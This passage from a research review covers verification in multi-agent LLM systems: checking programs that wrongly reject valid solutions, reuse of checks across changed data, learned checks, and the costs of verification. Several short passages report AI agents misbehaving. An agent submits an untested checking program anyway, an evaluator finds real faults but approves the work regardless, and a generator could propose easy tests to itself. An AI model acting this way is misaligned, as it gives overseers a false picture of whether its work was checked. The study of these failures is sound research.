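Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The share of valid solutions they accepted varied widely by kind of task, averaging 79% for tool calls, 40% for code and 28% for states across the 19 models. GPT-6 Astra's programs accepted 93%, 78% and 31%, respectively.

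On average, the programs accepted between 1% and 14% of the deliberate attempts to pass, depending on the model. But a program can also achieve a low rate by rejecting nearly everything. For state tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs accepted none of these attempts, but they also accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

### Verifiers that reject everything

Most programs accept either all valid solutions or none, so GPT-6 Astra's 67.4% does not mean that a typical program rejects about a third of them. Yin and colleagues found that, in records for nine models, programs that rejected every case, valid or not, produced 88–96% of all false rejections.

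The same pattern appeared when GPT-6 Astra wrote a separate set of programs under four settings. In each setting, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected everything. In the setting with 75, the full set accepted 64% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones on average. These averages imply that the other 147 programs accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones, so most of those 147 were accurate.

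Running one correct solution through each program would therefore expose most of the bad ones, but a planner usually has no correct solution when it writes a check. Although the agents in this study could write their own solutions to test their programs, this often failed to reveal the problem.

In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra had to write a program to verify that a solution submitted a credit-card application and recorded why a customer wanted to close an account. The program accepted only solutions that used tools on a list, so that it would reject unrelated changes to the bank's records. GPT-6 Astra left out a tool that the task allowed and that only looks up the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used this tool, so the program rejected them all.

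The agent's own test solution did not use the missing tool, so the test could not have exposed the error. The test also failed, because the agent had used up its allowance for running things in the environment. The agent acknowledged it had not confirmed that a correct solution would pass, but submitted the program anyway.

### Self-tests that share the check's assumption

A successful self-test can be just as misleading. In a task to fix a bug in Django, a web framework, the checking program GPT-6 Astra wrote rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`. All four valid solutions changed a file with that name. When the agent tested its program, the program accepted a fix in a different file and rejected an incorrect fix, as expected, but neither test covered the restriction on file names.

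With a different harness, the same model wrote a program for this task that protected the test files without banning that file name. This program accepted all four valid solutions and rejected all ten invalid ones, so the ban was not needed to catch any of them.

Qwen3.7 Plus made a similar mistake in a task about DNA sequences. One function had an optional setting that defaulted to "insertion", but the agent's checking program treated the setting as blank when a solution left it out. The agent's own tests passed because every correct solution in them spelled out the setting. The program then rejected four of the nine valid solutions.

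Yin and colleagues traced the faults in 16 programs to conditions that the task did not require. In eight cases, the agent had tested the program only on solutions that the mistaken condition allowed. In the other eight, the agent never saw a correct solution pass. They chose these programs to explain failures, so the even split does not show how common each problem is.

Yin and colleagues suggest that an agent should trace each condition to something in the task, then test it with a solution that differs in a way the task allows. In the Django task, this would mean trying a fix in another file, since more tests of the same fix would not help. They did not test whether following this advice improves the programs.

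Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort did not solve the problem. Its score rose by 0.5 points in one harness and fell by 1.3 in the other. The agent also used up its allowance of 20 runs in the environment much more often at high effort. In the common harness, it did so on 77 of the 127 state and code tasks, compared with four at low effort. On 30 of 32 customer-service tasks, the high-effort agent used up its allowance before it first wrote the program, so it had no runs left to test it.

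Scores changed more with the harness, but not in a consistent direction. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2, the best in the study, when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The four GPT models scored 4 to 27 points lower in OpenAI's Codex than in the common harness. Reasoning settings also differed between harnesses, so the software alone may not explain these changes.

### Why does one study find loose checks and the other strict ones?

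VeriMAP's checks mostly accepted wrong answers, while the programs in VerifierBench mostly rejected right ones. Neither study tested why, so the explanation that follows is an interpretation.

Part of the difference probably comes from when the researchers measured the errors. VerifierBench tests each program on a fixed set of solutions. VeriMAP's figures seem to describe the answers left after retries, where wrong answers that pass the checks are overrepresented.

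The checks also differ in how much variation they must accept. VeriMAP's planner tells the executor what to produce and what to name each output, so correct outputs can vary less. In VerifierBench, the program has to accept solutions reached by any permitted route, and it can easily end up requiring one particular route.

Finally, some requirements are easier to write down than others. A check on an olympiad answer may test its form and a few necessary conditions without showing that the answer is correct. Software tasks give an agent more specific requirements to test, but also more opportunities to demand something unnecessary. VeriMAP's results fit this explanation, since most of its false rejections were on the two programming datasets.

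When the requirements are explicit, both kinds of error can be rare. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 820 pieces of writing with stated requirements, such as a word count, a keyword or a positive tone. In its system, NSVIF, a model lists the requirements and writes code to check those that code can test. A judging model checks the rest, and a logic solver combines the results. With GPT-4.1, NSVIF accepted 23 of 429 unsatisfactory texts (5%) and rejected 18 of 391 satisfactory ones (5%). GPT-4.1 as an ordinary judge accepted 347 of the unsatisfactory texts (81%) and rejected two of the satisfactory ones.

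All 23 of NSVIF's false acceptances happened because GPT-4.1 changed the text while copying it into the check, and the changed version met the requirements. Having a program pass the original text directly to the check, as VeriMAP does with its named outputs, should prevent this.

The method also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF accepted only 24.5% of satisfactory texts and did worse overall than the same model used as an ordinary judge. GPT-4o-mini often tried to use code to check requirements that needed judgment. For example, it tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

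### Can a check be reused when the data change?

Reusing a check when the same task comes up again would save the effort of writing a new one, but the right result may depend on the starting data. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentProofBench* with tasks in four web services, including the project tracker Linear and the file store Box.

In one task, an agent has to assign a garden plot to Rashida and "keep its initial status". The plot's status was "Active" when DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote programs to check the result, and one of these programs required the status to be "Active" afterwards. When the researchers changed the initial status to "Dormant", this program rejected the correct result and accepted one that wrongly changed the status to "Active". Another of the model's programs compared the final status with the initial one and was right in both situations.

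Ning and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 tasks. DeepSeek Flash and Pro each wrote two programs per task, or 96 each. The researchers told both models to work out any requirements that depended on the starting data, then changed those data so that the right result was different. They also gave each program a result that had been right before the change but was now wrong.

| | DeepSeek Flash | DeepSeek Pro |
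|---|---|---|
| No errors with the original data | 89 of 96 | 83 of 96 |
| No errors with the changed data | 83 of 96 | 81 of 96 |
| No errors with the changed data or the further test | 82 of 96 | 79 of 96 |
| Same requirement, but newly written for the changed data | 82 of 96 | 86 of 96 |

Most programs could be reused, at least with these instructions. Ning and colleagues also compared average accuracy, giving equal weight to valid and invalid results. Reused programs were less accurate than new ones by 1.6 points for Flash and 5.0 points for Pro. Both confidence intervals include zero, but Pro's extends to a 10-point loss.

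The programs were stricter than a model that judged each result afresh. On tasks that required the right set of items, programs written by DeepSeek Flash accepted 3.5% of invalid results, while the same model accepted 31.7% when it judged them directly. But the programs also accepted only 77.8% of valid results, compared with 98.6% for the model.

### When a false rejection does damage

Ning and colleagues also measured what happens when these programs control an agent's work. They recorded 44 runs on 22 tasks and assigned each a program written by DeepSeek Pro. The program determined whether the result was delivered. If it did not accept the result, the agent was told so without a reason and could continue up to twice.

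When the agents finished on their own, 42 of the 44 results were already right. When the verifier programs were in control, the system delivered only 33 right results. Asking the agents to keep checking their work without a verifier preserved all 42.

A repeat of the test started partway through each run. The programs again led to 33 correct deliveries, compared with 42 when the agents received only the request to continue. Across both tests, the programs withheld 17 results, 13 of which were correct.

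False rejections could also make an agent undo good work. In one run, the agent correctly assigned some issues to the current Backend team, but the program rejected the result because it checked for the old team. The agent then moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted the wrong result. A more informative message might have changed the outcome, but an accurate report of the failed condition would have pointed the agent to the old team.

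Almost all the damage came from programs that made errors on the changed data. Of the 33 assigned programs without such errors, 32 led to correct deliveries in both tests, compared with only one of the 11 with errors. Testing a check before using it could therefore prevent much of the harm, but this requires results already labelled as right or wrong for the new data.

Many false rejections have simple causes. Ning and colleagues examined 149 of them, from 22 programs, and found that 109 involved how a value or identifier was written. With help from another model, they edited the programs to accept all 149 results. The edited programs still rejected all 18 invalid results available for comparison. To make these edits, the researchers had to know that the rejections were mistakes.

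### Learning from labelled examples

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, automate this kind of correction. Their system starts with a set of model outputs, each labelled as right or wrong:

1. A model writes several small sets of Python checks.
2. The system runs them on the labelled outputs.
3. It shows a model examples of false acceptances and false rejections, and the model diagnoses what is wrong with the checks.
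4. The model adds, removes or rewrites checks, and the system tests the new versions.
5. After 20 rounds of changes, the system keeps the set that best matches the labels, preferring smaller sets when scores are close.

The final sets contained one to six checks. The table shows their F1 scores before and after the search. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and penalizes both false acceptances and false rejections. The search used answers by GPT-4.1, and the researchers then tried the same checks on answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

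| Benchmark | GPT-5.4's checks: GPT-4.1's answers | GPT-5.4's checks: Gemini's answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks: GPT-4.1's answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks: Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 39 → 80 | 50 → 75 | 47 → 63 | 66 → 77 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47 → 80 | 44 → 79 | 39 → 64 | 41 → 59 |
| ComplexFuncBench (tool calls) | 30 → 85 | 50 → 50 | 56 → 96 | 24 → 74 |
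| IFBench (following instructions) | 29 → 43 | 25 → 37 | 29 → 82 | 25 → 80 |

The scores on GPT-4.1's answers are inflated because the search used the same labels to choose the checks. The scores on Gemini's answers are better evidence. Across five models and four benchmarks, the search raised 16 of these 20 scores, left three unchanged and lowered one. GPT-5.4's checks for tool calls improved by 55 points on GPT-4.1's answers but not at all on Gemini's, so the search probably fitted them to features of GPT-4.1's answers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini answered the same problems, so the experiment does not show how well the checks work on new ones.

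The code may also depend on a language model for the difficult part. Before the checks run, a model extracts the information they need from the problem and the answer. One of the final AIME checks compares the answer with a "reference answer" from this step. The published prompt for the step includes no answer key, so the model would presumably have to solve the problem itself, and the comparison would be only as reliable as that solution.

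Learning from labels works better for recurring tasks, such as completing the same kind of form, than for a subtask that a planner has just created. Nobody has labelled any outputs for a new subtask, and the executor may need to run it only once.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also let GPT-4.1 use the best checks as tools before giving its final answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy on IFBench rose from 34.7% to 51.7%, or 51 more of the 300 tasks. The gains on other benchmarks were much smaller, at four to seven tasks each. The system had developed the checks on the same benchmark tasks, and the researchers did not compare the results with those of a model that simply reviewed its draft again.

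## When is checking worth its cost?

Checking costs money when the planner writes a check, when the verifier runs it, and when a rejection leads to more work. The cost of that extra work is easy to overlook because it is counted as the executor's spending.

### What VeriMAP's checks cost

Xu and colleagues calculated the model fees per task with GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini as the executor and judge. VeriMAP generally cost more than a single agent, with a difference on the order of $0.001 per task. On MultiHopRAG, the one test set where it clearly beat GPT-4.1 alone, the extra cost would be about one cent per additional right answer.

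In VeriMAP, the executors took the largest share of the cost, followed by the verifier and then the planner, even though GPT-4.1 costs about 13 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. The planner's share was higher than in the system with a generic verifier, because VeriMAP's planner writes the checks as well as the plan.

On the two programming test sets, the verifier accounted for a much smaller share of the total cost in VeriMAP than in the system with a generic verifier. Running a Python check incurs no model fees, whereas a judging model has to read the material every time. Part of the drop may instead come from VeriMAP's executors retrying more often, which raises the total cost and so lowers the verifier's share.

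A rough calculation shows how a check written in code can cost less than one written in natural language. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the average Python check was 382 characters long, or about 95 tokens, which GPT-4.1 would write for about $0.0008. A natural-language check was shorter and would cost about $0.0004 to write. But if GPT-4o-mini reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 to apply it, each run adds another $0.0004. The code is then cheaper from the second run onwards.

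The cost gap between VeriMAP and the generic verifier was larger on easy tasks such as GSM8K than on Olympiads. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra verification has limited use on easy tasks. VeriMAP clearly beat the generic verifier on GSM8K, but GPT-4.1 alone did about as well, so a developer might not need the team.

### What VMAO's checks cost

The market research system VMAO costs far more per query:

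| Average per query | Single agent | Fixed sequence of agents | VMAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100,000 | 350,000 | 850,000 |
| Time | 165 seconds | 420 seconds | 900 seconds |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

Zhang and colleagues report that verification used 16% of the tokens in a typical query and replanning another 5%. For a query of average length, verification used 136,000 tokens, more than the single agent used in total. Execution used 61% of the tokens, including those spent on retries after failed checks.

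The fixed sequence gained 0.4 points of completeness with 250,000 extra tokens, and VMAO gained another 0.7 with 500,000 more. Both gains are about 0.15 points per 100,000 tokens, so these averages don't show that planning and checking used tokens more efficiently than simply adding agents. Zhang and colleagues did not test a single agent that could use 850,000 tokens. Still, they estimate that such research usually takes people two to four weeks, and by that standard 15 minutes of computing may be worthwhile.

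Checking took up a substantial share of programming agents' work in three studies, though each measured something different. In *Tokenomics* (2026), code review took 59.4% of ChatDev's tokens over 30 tasks, but this phase includes revising the code as well as criticising it. In *LoLBench* (2026), which examined 28 agents working on large software systems, verification took 23.5% of new input tokens (those not reused from a cache) during the first attempt and 36.6% during repairs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), validation made up 16.6% of an agent's rounds of work.

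### An evaluator that uses the program

*Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, describes a system that builds whole applications. A planner expands a short request into a product specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator tests it. All three agents run on Claude.

The planner leaves out technical details because Rajasekaran was concerned that a mistake in them would spread to later work. Before each stage, or "sprint", the generator therefore proposes what it will build and how to test it, the evaluator reviews the proposal, and they exchange files until they agree. One sprint contract, for a level editor, had 27 criteria. Unlike VeriMAP's executors, the generator knows the criteria in advance and helps to write them. This avoids surprises, but the generator can also propose easy tests, and a lenient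 evaluator could accept them, weakening the standard before work begins.

After the sprint, the evaluator operates the running program in a browser as a user would, and tests its database and internal interfaces. If any criterion falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a report. In one case, a tool that should have filled a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user began and ended the drag. The code contained a function for filling rectangles, so an evaluator that only read the code might have missed the fault.

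Rajasekaran gave this system and a single agent the same request, for a program that makes simple video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5.

| | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent's program looked plausible, but the game did not respond to the controls. The three agents produced a playable game, though it had flaws such as a wall too high to jump over. Checking explains only part of the 22-fold difference in cost, because the planner asked for 16 features, far more than the single agent attempted.

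In a later run with Opus 4.6, the system built a music production program in under four hours for $124.70, of which $0.46 went to the planner.

| Round | Building | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71.08 | $3.24 |
| 2 | $36.89 | $3.09 |
| 3 | $5.88 | $4.06 |
| Total | $113.85 | $10.39 |

Evaluation was only 8% of the total cost, but the second and third rounds of building, done in response to the evaluator's reports, were another 34%. Evaluation and the extra building together added 74% to the cost of planning and building once. The evaluator did find serious gaps, such as a record button that did not record and audio clips that users could not move.

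Rajasekaran removed parts of the system as the models improved. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work early as its context window filled up, so an earlier version of the system restarted it with an empty context window and a handover note. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so Rajasekaran removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. Rajasekaran kept the planner because the generator built fewer features without it. The evaluator stayed too, but Rajasekaran found it unnecessary for tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably alone.

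The dollar figures exclude the human work needed to make the evaluator useful. In early runs, it found real faults but then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. Rajasekaran read its logs and rewrote its instructions over several rounds before its grading seemed reasonable.

These are case reports, not a controlled experiment. Rajasekaran judged the programs personally. The comparison with a single agent changed the plan, the checking and the amount of work at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

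### Checks that need no model

In the *VReAct* pilot study (September 2026), eight of the nine corrections came from checks in ordinary code and one came from a judging model. The code tests simple properties, such as whether an answer exists and whether it has the right type (a person for a "who" question). A correction here means that the agent changed its answer and the new one passed, which does not guarantee that the new answer was right.

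The code checks needed no model calls, but the retries did. The agent with code checks still averaged slightly fewer model calls per run (11.8) than the plain agent (12.0), which always ran to its 12-step limit. When the researchers removed the limit, the plain agent repeated the same tool call until the model's provider cut it off. A cheap check can therefore save money just by stopping a hopeless run.

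Planning lowered accuracy even with these checks in place, and runs that carried out a plan took 43% more steps than runs that did not.

But the evidence is thin. The pilot consisted of 47 runs on five questions with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers could score only 37 of the runs. They report that repeated runs gave identical results, so the checked agent's eight right answers in ten runs amount to only four questions out of five. The checked agents also had controls that the plain agent lacked, including one that blocked repeated actions, which alone might have prevented the endless loops.

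Such simple checks missed an error when an agent had to name the son of an Italian navigator who had explored a coast for England. The correct answer was Sebastian Cabot, but the agent picked the wrong navigator in its second step and went on from there to James Cook. Every intermediate result passed the checks because it had the right type and appeared in the source texts.

The judge made only one correction, to an agent that had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. The researchers later wrote three lines of code to catch this mistake. They suggest using a judge while developing a system, writing code checks for the errors it keeps finding, and then using the judge only for questions of meaning.

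### Which outputs to check

When a check does need a model, a system can save money by checking only some outputs. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) tested this with a programming agent. Checking only in the closing phase covered 4% of steps, and the agent solved 76.6% of tasks at 1.29 times the cost of running unchecked. Checking every fifth step covered 21% of steps, but the agent solved slightly fewer tasks (75.0%). With a small model as the verifier, the agent solved 76.0% of tasks at 1.28 times the unchecked cost.

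If several agents answer the same question, a system could also check the answers they disagree on. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) examines this idea using an exact calculation instead of real agents. Nine workers vote on a yes-or-no question, and the majority decides. In 90% of cases, each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In the remaining 10%, something such as a faulty source misleads them all, and each worker is wrong 80% of the time (90% in a second version).

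A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's answer. The best cases to check are those where the majority is most likely to be wrong. The model's formulas give these chances:

| Votes | Majority wrong, if workers err 80% of the time when misled | Majority wrong, if workers err 90% of the time when misled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6 to 3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7 to 2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
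| 8 to 1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9 to 0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

In the first version, close votes are the least reliable. In the second, unanimous votes are less reliable than five-to-four votes, because misled workers often all make the same mistake. Out of 1,000 cases, about 160 end in a unanimous vote, and about 39 of those votes are wrong.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni then compared three ways to choose which cases to check, each using the same number of checks. "Close votes" are splits of five to four or six to three, about a quarter of all cases. The table shows how often the final answer is wrong.

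| Which cases the verifier checks | Workers err 80% of the time when misled | Workers err 90% of the time when misled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Random cases | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Cases where a check helps most | 7.93% | 6.73% |

Checking close votes is the best policy in the first version, but in the second it is worse than checking at random. The best policy in the second version is to check unanimous votes first, then five-to-four votes.

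A developer can't tell from the votes alone which version is closer to reality. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest collecting reliable labels for a sample of cases at each vote margin and measuring how often the majority and the verifier are wrong. Their model also assumes that every check costs the same and that workers differ only by chance. But confident shared errors occur in practice, as when Kohli's panel made unanimous mistakes.

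### Would more attempts be a better use of the money?

Instead of running a verifier, a system can use the same computation to generate more answers and choose the most common one by voting. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared these options on mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The verifier wrote 32 assessments of each solution. It looked better than voting when the researchers counted only the number of solutions, but when they included the computation for the assessments, it needed eight times as much computation to match voting. It eventually did 3.8% better than voting could, using 128 times the computation.

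Verification was worthwhile there only after extra votes stopped helping, at around 128 solutions. Most agent systems generate far fewer. But voting only works when a program can compare the answers, which rules out most reports and many intermediate outputs.

A system can combine the two approaches. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) split a fixed budget of 36 between separate solutions and candidates for each step, and used a verifier to guide the choice of candidates. Six to nine solutions with four to six candidates per step usually worked best.

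### When a check pays

As before, p is the chance that an output is right, and the verifier accepts right outputs at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Let c be the price of a check, B the saving from catching a wrong output (after paying to correct it), and H the cost of rejecting a right one. A check pays for itself if

(1 − p)(1 − f)B > c + p(1 − t)H.

Suppose a check costs $0.10, a false rejection costs $1, and the verifier accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If the executor is right 60% of the time, 100 checks catch 28 wrong outputs and reject 6 right ones. The checks and false rejections cost $16 in total, so checking pays if each caught error saves more than $0.57. If the executor is right 98% of the time, 100 checks catch 1.4 wrong outputs and reject 9.8 right ones, and each caught error must save more than $14.

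Whether checking is worth its cost therefore depends heavily on the base error rate, which fits Rajasekaran's experience with Opus 4.6. *HALLMARK* (2026) similarly found that language models, which cost about 100 times as much as rule-based tools for checking citations, were worth using mainly where false citations were common or a person would review the rejections.

The value of catching an error depends on how the output is used. Early outputs that many others rely on are usually the best candidates for a check that takes a lot of time or compute, because their errors spread furthest. An output that triggers a payment or reaches a customer may also warrant one, even if no other agent uses it.

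On the cost side, false rejections can matter more than the price of the check. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the expected cost of n steps when a perfect verifier makes the executor retry each step until it succeeds:

n(1 + c) / (1 − e),

where e is the chance that an attempt is wrong and c is now the price of a check as a fraction of the price of an attempt. For four steps, a 40% error rate and a check at a tenth of the price, the total is 7.3 times the price of one attempt. Making the check free would reduce this only to 6.7. If the verifier also rejected half of all right outputs, the total would double to 14.7.

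The formulas treat the verifier's error rates as fixed, but a verifier may fail in the same cases as the executor. In the first version of the nine-vote model, suppose that whatever misleads the workers always misleads the verifier too. Checking every case then gives wrong answers 11.80% of the time, slightly more than the 11.57% without checks. Checking only the five-to-four votes still reduces errors to 10.39%, because many errors in those votes come from chance rather than a shared cause. To catch errors from a shared cause, the verifier needs evidence that the executor did not rely on, such as the behaviour of the running program or a data file from the report's publisher.
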